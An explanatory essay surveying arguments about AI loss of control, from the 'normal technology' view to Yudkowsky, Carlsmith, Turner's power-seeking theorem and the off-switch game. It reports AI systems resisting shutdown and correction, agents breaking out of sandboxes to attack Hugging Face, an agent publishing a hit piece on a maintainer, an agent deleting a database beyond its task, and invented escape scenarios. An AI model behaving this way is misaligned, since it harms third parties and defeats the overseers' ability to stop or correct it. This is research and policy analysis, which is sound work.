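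A more serious weakness of relying on liability is that lawsuits can do little about harm that is irreversible or too large for any company to compensate. A lawsuit requires damage that has already happened, proof of what caused it, and a defendant who can pay, so it suits the insurer's stolen records well. For harm short of that extreme, holding companies responsible and tracking loss of control require some of the same evidence. For example, a court deciding whether a developer had been negligent would want to know whether the developer's own tests had shown the model ignoring orders to stop.

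Treating the whole subject as fiction may also leave critics who want strict rules for companies with less say over the rules for agents. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that the American left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI's potential and has ceded the debate to the right.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, meaning that it could transform society while people and institutions still decide how. They accept that its capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they deny that people must therefore lose control of it.

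Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A model might be able to plan a bank's investments better than any employee, but it has no power over the money until the bank connects it to the accounts. Capability leads to loss of control only if it turns into power and people then lose control of that power. Those who fear superintelligence tend to regard the growth of power as unstoppable, so they put their hopes in alignment, which means training systems to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to stop highly capable systems from gaining that much power.

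They expect organisations to hand over power slowly. Factory owners saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because they had to redesign their buildings and working practices around it. AlphaZero mastered games in a few hours by playing against itself, but a similar cycle of practice and improvement took more than two decades for self-driving cars, because mistakes on real roads are dangerous and developers could expand each round of testing only a little.

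The slow pace gives people time to find out which systems are unreliable. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with the example of a robot whose owner sends it to the shop to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system consequential work only after it has done less critical work reliably, so one that took its instructions this literally would never get access to the world's resources.

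One objection is that a system might behave well during the trial period and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an important engineering problem. Defenders can look for deception by examining a model's internal workings and by using other AI systems, and they can add safeguards outside the model in case both methods fail.

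Many of those safeguards come from older fields. Auditors can check a system before deployment, designers can make its actions reversible, and circuit breakers can halt it when a measurement crosses a limit. A simpler and more reliable AI system can supervise a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor have less confidence in requiring a person to approve every action, because the person tends to start approving actions without scrutiny, or the company loses business to a less careful competitor. They predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI, and that companies will control it mostly for commercial reasons, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable.

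They therefore call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They use "speculative" to mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They say this uncertainty is a reason to study the danger, but they don't think it justifies restricting who may build AI.

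### Resilience as an answer to AI risk

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy of resilience, meaning a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working. It involves preparing before harm occurs, both to make harm less likely and to limit the damage. They prefer resilience to precaution because they doubt that anyone can reliably identify AI's risks before deployment. They think liability works better than precaution but is hard to apply when nobody can prove what caused the damage.

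Their many proposed measures include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, requiring transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, building early-warning systems, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They expect all of these to help however AI develops. They also favour making powerful models widely available, through competition and open publication, but they admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they would proceed cautiously and stay ready to change course.

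The same defences can work against both criminals and runaway AI agents. A language model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so training it to refuse fraudsters has limited value. An email filter at the receiving end doesn't depend on the model refusing, and it blocks a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI agent sent it.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on publishing models. The knowledge needed to build these models is already widespread, and training costs keep falling, so they think enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh. If nonproliferation succeeded and most applications relied on a few companies' models, one flaw could expose all of them, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only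 those companies' own researchers would have the deep access that safety research requires.

According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, their work implies that new safety laws aimed at catastrophe from AGI would be premature. This fairly describes their views on licences and bans but leaves out the legal duties they support, several of which would help people notice an agent slipping out of control.

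Governments that wanted to follow this advice would need a way to measure their resilience. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a way to assess a country's vulnerability and resilience to the risks of advanced AI, partly because tests of the models have limited power to predict harm.

Resilience is a weaker answer to loss of control, which is by definition hard or impossible to reverse. A hospital can recover from a cyberattack if its staff have backups and still run the building, but after a loss of control, people may not have what they need to carry out a recovery plan. Better cybersecurity could still make loss of control less likely by leaving an agent fewer ways to spread.

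### The November 2026 restatement

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani, when the three announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts people's views on two axes, how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and organisational inertia.

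Many AI chief executives believe AI has great potential but ignore the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues note with some surprise that some of the industry's strongest critics do the same, and see slowing the technology as the main way to keep people safe. Others understand the bottlenecks well but want to preserve existing institutions, and resist even self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously. For example, if clinical trials would delay drugs that AI discovers, they would ask how to make the trials faster.

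Most of this was already in the 2025 essay, but the views on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates research into AI, have changed. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that such automation would probably grow gradually, and that the speed of progress in AI methods did not directly affect AI's impacts. Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to test regularly whether agents can do open-ended research, for early warning. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between work with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended work.

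They also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and treat alignment as only one of many defences. Narayanan sounded more comfortable in his World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, which describe preparation for catastrophic risks as unfinished but "on track". These two claims are hard to reconcile if resilience is as central as he thinks.

### Competition, and agents inside AI companies

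Some critics of the normal-technology view argue that AI is spreading much faster than electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. They reply that a computer cost far more, and that the figures ignore how much people use the product. *AI is not normal technology* counters that such surveys leave out use through companies' own software and probably miss the heaviest users. It also argues that social media and smartphones, which spread within years, are better comparisons. For loss of control, though, average adoption may matter less than what the boldest organisation does.

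Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulation can stop competing organisations from cutting corners on safety, as it has in other industries. American steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all ran dangerous businesses that harmed other people, until regulation made them pay for the harm. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has done best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

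Their own counterexample is social media, where researchers still cannot agree on what harm recommendation algorithms do and regulators have been slow to act. Harm from an agent that hid its activity would be closer to this case than to a car crash, which leaves a wreck and a known manufacturer. Cruise also faced a regulator that could take away its licence, whereas the standards that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 are voluntary.

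Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about races between countries, because a country that adopts unsafe AI mostly suffers the accidents itself. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one in nuclear weapons. But an escaped agent could copy itself to servers abroad, spreading the accident beyond the country that adopted it. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, though they agree it is a concern. Governments may be most willing to accept a poorly tested system in that setting, for fear that an enemy will deploy one first.

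The most damaging reply is that AI companies can give a model power before they release it. The argument that systems must prove themselves first assumes a cautious buyer, such as a hospital or a bank, that starts with small jobs. But an AI company can give a new model code to run and networks to explore while its own staff are still finding out what the model does. If the model might speed up the company's research, a rival's progress is a reason to do this early. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were still in OpenAI's training and tests, the stage at which an unreliable system should fail harmlessly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that companies neglect safety when they can leave others to bear the consequences.

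Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that running an agent on real machines is a kind of deployment whether or not a customer is involved, so least privilege, monitoring and circuit breakers apply inside a laboratory as they would in a bank. They also warned in their 2025 essay against developers building large organisations of AI agents under their own control. But a bank's customers and regulators can check its work, while outsiders can check an AI company's unreleased agents only if they are given access. The transparency rules that Narayanan and Kapoor support would therefore have to cover what agents can access before release, as well as the products released later.

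## The case that loss of control outweighs other AI risks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute think outside scrutiny would come too late once a company had built a superintelligent agent. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with methods like today's. They therefore set loss of control apart from other AI risks. People can learn from a wave of fraud and prepare better for the next one, but on this view nobody would survive a loss of control to learn from it.

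Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, reaches a similar conclusion on broader grounds. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that people will lose control of AGI or hand control to it. He argues that a company whose rivals use AI to decide faster must also delegate more decisions to it, until its chief executive does little except click "yes, go ahead". Perfectly obedient AGI would worry him too, because rival countries would see it as a threat and might go to war to stop it.

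David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence. In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) points to three incidents in three weeks in which agents did things nobody had asked for. He wants governments to enforce a global shutdown of advanced AI development by controlling or eliminating the chips it depends on.

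The worry dates from the early years of computing. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control, and in a radio talk the same year he mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments as a way to keep them subservient. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". He called such a machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

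### From useful agents to a struggle for control

Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "want" to describe behaviour. In their sense, a chess program wants to win because it finds moves that lead towards a win whatever its opponent plays, even though it has no feelings about winning. Companies will pay for agents that finish long jobs despite obstacles, so developers reward models for getting round problems such as a failed login or a missing file. An agent that is good at this is also harder to divert from whatever it is working towards.

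Developers cannot choose exactly what goal an AI system ends up with. They repeatedly adjust billions of numbers in the model until its outputs score well, rather than writing a goal into it, which is why Krueger, like Yudkowsky and Soares, says that AI systems are "grown". Many different goals would lead to the same scores, as they did for the agent that ran past the coin.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness when sweet food was a source of energy. People now manufacture sweeteners that contain almost no energy, which nobody studying their ancestors would have predicted. Similarly, a model that learned to please its users might, with more power and options, pursue something that coincided with pleasing them only during training. Aguirre adds that good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals, since human psychopaths know how others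 expect them to behave and can act accordingly when it suits them.

An agent pursues instrumental goals because they help it reach another goal. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that capable agents with very different goals would pursue the same few instrumental goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and listed five such goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and gaining resources.

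Suppose a pension fund tells an agent to make the fund as large as possible in ten years. The fund will probably end up smaller if someone switches the agent off or retrains it to prefer safe bonds. More computing power and more influence over regulators would make the fund larger. The agent therefore has reasons to avoid shutdown, resist correction and gain power, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike people. Aguirre sees the same pattern in companies, which acquire political power and become secretive because doing so helps them make a profit.

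All this gives an agent a reason to resist people, but it doesn't show that the agent would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence would win, though they don't claim to know how. An amateur playing the best chess program can likewise predict that he will lose without being able to predict its moves. They also think developers would get only one attempt, because engineers can test their safeguards on systems too weak to escape, but the safeguards then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so.

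The chess comparison is partly circular. Both chess players start with the same pieces, whereas a model starts with only the access that people give it. Exceptionally intelligent people have also never taken over the world through intelligence alone. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that no person could copy himself onto thousands of machines, and that companies are already giving agents a great deal of access. How much power an AI could gain through intelligence alone is still one of the least certain parts of the argument.

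### Carlsmith's conditions

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the argument into parts that readers can accept or reject one at a time. He limited it to systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as hacking, scientific research, persuasion or military strategy.
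- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans to reach objectives, using a model of how the world works.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, what it would gain from having power over people and its surroundings.

A program that only predicts how proteins fold might far surpass any biologist at that task and still lack the other two properties. Carlsmith then gave a probability to each of six claims, assuming the earlier ones were true.

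| Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building flawed ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
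| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Someone who now considered the first two claims certain but kept his other figures would get about 10%. Someone who also gave each of the remaining four claims 95% would get 81%. Most of the gap between Carlsmith's original estimate and the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares therefore comes from disagreement about how hard it is to build a system that doesn't seek power, and whether people would stop one that did before the damage became permanent.

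### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Alexander Turner and four colleagues expressed part of the argument mathematically in their 2021 paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In a simple example, a machine can either switch off, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it reach any of three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward goes to a state the machine can reach only by staying on. A machine that always picks the highest reward will therefore avoid switching off in three quarters of cases. If staying on led to 99 possible states, it would avoid switching off in 99% of cases.

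The theorem extends this counting to larger environments with a particular symmetry, in which one choice keeps open a copy of everything the other offers, and more. For most ways of assigning rewards in these environments, the best policy keeps more options open. Turner and his colleagues call this seeking power, and avoiding shutdown is one example.

The theorem assumes a machine that acts perfectly in a world it fully understands. A 2022 paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the requirement of perfect choice and extended the result to any decision-maker that its designers could redirect towards many different goals by changing its settings. But both results count the goals a machine could have and don't estimate which ones training is likely to produce. A developer who rewards a model for stopping when asked is aiming for one of the six assignments in which switching off is best.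 The theorem shows that these are a small share of the possible assignments, but experiments are needed to find out whether developers can train a model to have one of them.

### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, asked in 2017 when a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off. In their off-switch game, a machine considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to a human, who either allows the action or switches the machine off. The machine's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it has incomplete information about what that is.

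Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. A faultless human would allow the action only when it was good, so deferring to the human yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine does best by leaving the off switch alone, because the human's decision reflects information the machine lacks.

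Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e, which contributes 6(1 − e), and a bad one with probability e, which subtracts 4e. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10e, which is less than 2, the value of acting at once, when e exceeds 0.4. This threshold equals the probability the machine assigns to the action being bad. The same is true in general in this game, so the machine should defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong about the action than the machine would be if it went ahead.

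| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Human error rate above which acting pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A machine that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring to the human, and does worse by deferring if the human ever makes mistakes. The danger is greatest when the certainty is misplaced. If the true probability that the action is good is 60%, a machine that is certain will still act at once, and the human will get 2 on average instead of the 6 that deferring would give.

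The game suggests that developers could make machines accept correction by building in uncertainty about what people want. Yudkowsky has objected that the uncertainty would not last. Once a capable machine had learned what it could from people, it would learn nothing new from their objections. If it had misjudged what they want, it would then have no reason to let them correct it.

The game also assumes that the machine and the human have the same goal. If the machine instead gets 10 for completing the action whether or not it is good for the human, acting at once yields 10. Deferring to a faultless human yields 6 on average, because she stops the action 40% of the time. This machine would do best to disable the switch, and it would have more reason to do so under a supervisor who stops bad actions than under one who approves everything.

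### Do trained models behave like this?

These models describe ideal maximisers, which rank every outcome on a single scale and always choose the action that scores best. Trained AI systems need not behave that way. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026) called it a "hidden assumption" that an AI system must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Language models first learn to predict human writing, from which they pick up a variety of human habits, including following instructions. A model with a mix of weak and conflicting tendencies could misbehave in many ways without ever carrying out a long plan to gain power.

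In the discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* on the web forum LessWrong, one reader replied that the single-mindedness of AI agents is the conclusion of a careful argument, not a hidden assumption. The argument is that conflicting habits waste effort, so the more developers reward results on long and difficult tasks, the more they will favour models that push consistently towards a result. An agent with several goals would also have a reason to stay switched on, because shutdown would interfere with all of them.

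This reply shows that mixed motives don't remove the incentive to resist shutdown, but not that the incentive would outweigh a trained habit of obedience. Most people have projects that prison would interrupt, yet they don't fight the police. Aguirre and Krueger both point to tests in which models resisted shutdown, though researchers disagree about how much these tests show.

Another objection is that agents built on language models may level off near human ability because they learn mostly from human writing. Such agents could not invent the new weapons described in the most extreme scenarios. They also could not easily improve themselves, since a new model needs weeks or months of training on expensive hardware, and people would have to approve that training. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, made a related argument in Seoul in October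 2026. According to the Korean news site iNews24, he said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. He also said that outside mathematics and software, AI only reproduces what people already know.

Those exceptions are large, because breaking into computers and doing AI research both depend heavily on software skills. Developers can also reward a model for any answer that a computer can check, and that method has no built-in limit at the human level. In a comment attached to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from AI company employees, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI described "superhuman feats of software engineering" and breakthroughs in mathematics. Even if there were a limit on what one agent could do, thousands of agents working together could exceed it.

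The need for human approval is a weak safeguard too, because AI companies want to automate their research and would approve the training themselves. The speed of the resulting progress is less clear. Peter Slattery of MIT, who takes the out-of-control scenario seriously, told ABC News there was a lot of uncertainty about how feasible such a feedback loop is (*What are the top threats posed by AI*, 2026). If LeCun is right that progress would be gradual, people would have more time to react.

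### The July letter

Leaders of AI companies had endorsed part of this view before. In 2023 Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement, initiated by Krueger, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for any particular policy.

In July 2026, AI staff signed a letter asking the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 28 July). The number of signatories later reached 1,171, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

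The letter's only request is for the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and it doesn't mention extinction or rank loss of control above other dangers.

The comments below the letter show how much the signatories' views differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with most of her comment. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies fear losing control of AI, but not that they think this danger outweighs all others.

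### The September warning

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Veiga (2026) reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that Coxon put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at 10%. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) bases his concern on two developments. AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He argues that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6–12 months such a swarm might be able to seize the whole internet using a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked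 computers) and might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expects the possible damage to keep growing after that if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

This claim is about what a swarm could do between March and September 2027, and it is much weaker than the claim that everyone will die. A botnet that nobody could remove would fit the definition of loss of control even if it killed no one. Anthropic returned to the subject in October, and Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quoted the company's warning that such a network has "no centralised point to shut off".

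Amodei proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would try to coordinate worldwide, including with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, notes that this step does not pause or slow Anthropic's training, and Amodei writes that pacing progress does not mean halting it.

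### How critics answered

Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reported that experts thought the botnet might not be feasible, and an expert quoted by Geo News saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the October warning. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, notes that one faulty software update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world in 2024. That shows how far a single failure can spread, but the update came from a security company that already had access to its customers' machines. A botnet would have to break in and keep control while defenders tried to remove it.

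Others disputed that the agents had escaped. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes and called the incidents totally preventable. Vishal Misra, a computing professor, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do".

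This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the agents had developed an ambition of their own, and better sandboxes might well have prevented the attack. But it does little to answer the argument about instrumental goals, which starts with an agent pursuing an ordinary goal that people gave it. OpenAI wanted high scores on a test of hacking skill, and its agents attacked another company while pursuing them. If Misra is right that the agents were trained to do this, training produced behaviour that the developer did not want, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

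Other critics questioned Amodei's motives or his remedy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf points out that supervisors work inside banks because governments require it, whereas evaluators who depend on an AI company for access or future jobs will struggle to stay independent. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, opposed any slowdown and told developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

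Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies to the charge of self-interest by citing the 2024 edition of the AI Impacts survey, which covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation, and more than half of those surveyed put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. Alexander adds that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies. That makes it unlikely that they invented the danger to sell products, but it doesn't answer Karpf's objection to letting them design their own supervision.

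The sharpest criticism came from people who fear loss of control more than Amodei does. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic is in practice racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and plans to pause for alignment research only after that. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead over competitors to be less than a month by then, which would leave very little time for the research. In a second essay, Amodei proposed laws that include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, but he still wants development to continue. He thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger. Krueger expects that no amount of investment will make these systems understandable or produce tests that prove them safe in the foreseeable future, so if he is right, slowing the race would only postpone the catastrophe.

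## The case against separating misuse from loss of control

Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and loss of control in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a short talk that he offered as a provocation. Ngo is an independent researcher who, according to the podcast Manifold, used to forecast the capabilities and risks of advanced AI on OpenAI's governance team. His proposal is unusual because even people who disagree about how much attention loss of control deserves usually agree that it is different from misuse.

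Ngo's argument starts with how agents change misuse. A criminal who uses AI as a tool to steal an insurer's records has to act at every stage, so investigators can watch what he does. If he uses an agent, he gives it an instruction and leaves it to work. An agent that attacks the insurer without being told to will go through much the same steps, such as scanning the servers, finding a flaw and copying the records. Ngo said the two attacks would look identical in many ways "except for the very first bit", which may not be the part that matters most.

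He thinks a developer who tried hard to prevent misuse would do much of the work needed to address misalignment. Software that monitors users can also monitor agents. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives a trigger that someone planted in training, and a deceptive model might behave normally until some situation makes it act very differently. In both cases, testers look for rare inputs that radically change the model's behaviour. A jailbreak is a message that gets a model to do something its developer forbade, and a hidden message from another AI system could have the same effect.

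Ngo also thinks the two categories hide differences that matter more to governments. Publishing a powerful model for download looks reckless if the worry is terrorists building bioweapons, but less reckless if the worry is states. He says that states have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, and that a state would have the AI whether or not anyone published it, while published models could help defenders. Similarly, a misaligned system on one server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one deployed throughout a major military.

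He would replace both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems trying to seize power illegitimately. Outsiders would often not need to know whether the people or the AI systems were in charge. The concept fits a coup better than the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in pursuit of a test score, which is hard to describe as an attempt to seize power.

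This objection predates AI agents. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) found the usual categories of misuse, misalignment and accident less helpful for thinking about specific scenarios. Grace thought it likely that AI would give some people what they wanted at the expense of distant or future resources that they didn't own or care about. This could happen without anyone wanting the damage or making a mistake.

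### Cases with more than one cause

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected it, and the agent published a 1,100-word attack on him. His follow-up post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reprinted, describes what he learned when the agent's operator came forward anonymously.

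The operator had released the agent as a "social experiment", to find and fix bugs in scientific software with very little guidance. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's configuration file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". The file also included an instruction not to be an asshole, and it contained no instruction to attack anyone. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack appeared.

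Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the piece without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. Even in the first case, he could not tell who had made the configuration file so combative, because the agent could edit it. He thinks the answer matters to safety researchers but changes little for everyone else. Personal harassment now takes little effort and is hard to trace, and if an agent can start harassing someone without being told to, a person could easily make one do it on purpose.

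*The Shadow Self* (2026) tries to separate misuse, malfunction and misalignment by cause. Misuse comes from deliberate elicitation, malfunction from unintentional failures such as insufficient training, and misalignment from the agent's own preferences or objectives. To apply this to MJ Rathbun, an investigator would have to know who wrote "Don't stand down" and why, but the only human witness was anonymous. The scheme also counts misuse as a type of loss of control, although a criminal whose agent obeys has not lost control of it.

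Careless permissions raise a similar difficulty. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical firm that authorises an agent to fix a storage overflow, after which the agent deletes the firm's main database. The agent may have been trying to free up space and chosen an action far broader than its task allowed, or it may have abandoned the repair and adopted destruction as its objective. The command is identical in both cases. The paper calls the overreach "capability misuse", even though no person set out to misuse anything. Either way, the firm needed a backup and should not have given the agent permission to delete the database.

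When an attacker hijacks an agent through prompt injection, at least three things have gone wrong. The attacker meant harm, the operator let the agent read untrusted pages while it held valuable passwords, and the model treated a stranger's text as an order. Calling the incident misuse is accurate, but it draws attention to the attacker, who may be harder to do anything about than the operator or the model.

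### Following orders

Four stories set in 2028 show how little an agent's obedience reveals about the danger it poses.

- **The trader:** A financial firm tells a model to trade using only the money it has been given. The model can also see the firm's data, and it learns to trade ahead of the firm's own customers, which is illegal. Nobody notices.
- **The kidnapping:** A terrorist group asks an agent to plan the blackmail of a government, and to present the plan before carrying it out. The agent decides that it needs a trial run. It tricks contractors into abducting a stranger by telling them it is for a surprise party. The group then rejects the plan, shuts down the machine and erases the logs, without ever learning that someone is locked in a room.
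- **The escape:** Testers at an AI company ask a model to build an autonomous version of itself. It copies itself out of the company. Because autonomous AI is widely illegal, the copy concludes that it must be malevolent, and starts to hide and gather resources.
- **The business:** The builders of a system tell it to choose its own goals. It earns money, pays them large dividends and consults them less and less, until it controls almost all the world's capital through intermediaries.

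In every story, the system is acting on something that people told it to do, so asking whether it followed orders doesn't separate the harmless cases from the catastrophic ones. It works better to ask whether anyone could still stop it. The financial firm could switch off its trader if it noticed the problem, and the terrorists did switch off their agent, though too late to help the person in the room. In the escape and business stories, it is doubtful that anyone could regain control.

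The stories are invented, and the last two assume very capable systems, but they show why the categories overlap. Misuse depends on intent, while loss of control depends on whether people can regain control. Sorting incidents into one or the other won't always work, because an incident can be both, like an agent that a terrorist releases and nobody can stop, or neither, like the trader.

### People can supply the planning

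Some critics of Carlsmith's argument reply that people could supply the planning and strategic awareness he thinks a dangerous system needs. An intelligence agency might own a system that is very good at hacking and persuasion but has no objectives. Its officers would choose the targets, decide when to hide and work out how to respond when someone discovered them. Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, also had no agency, and people did all the strategic thinking. If a few people used a far more powerful system to take permanent control, everyone else would be as powerless as if the system had taken control unprompted.

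These critics add that such a catastrophe could come sooner because it requires a less capable AI. That argument is weaker now. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay from July, points to an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of the model's reasoning ran to 125 pages, which the essay takes as clear evidence that the model could make and carry out long plans. If planning ability arrives along with other abilities, a catastrophe that relies on human planners will not come much sooner than one that doesn't.

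The argument against separating misuse from loss of control also depends on a difference between them. Its proponents point out that one person can direct only so many systems, and that people working with an AI leave messages and payments that investigators can trace. An agent acting alone would not have that limit and might leave fewer traces. This difference is a good reason to watch for both dangers, but it does not justify treating them as the same risk.

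### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture while every AI system did what its owner asked. This catastrophe would involve neither a malicious person nor a rebellious agent. An earlier essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told stories in which humanity dies out although no single human or machine is the cause.

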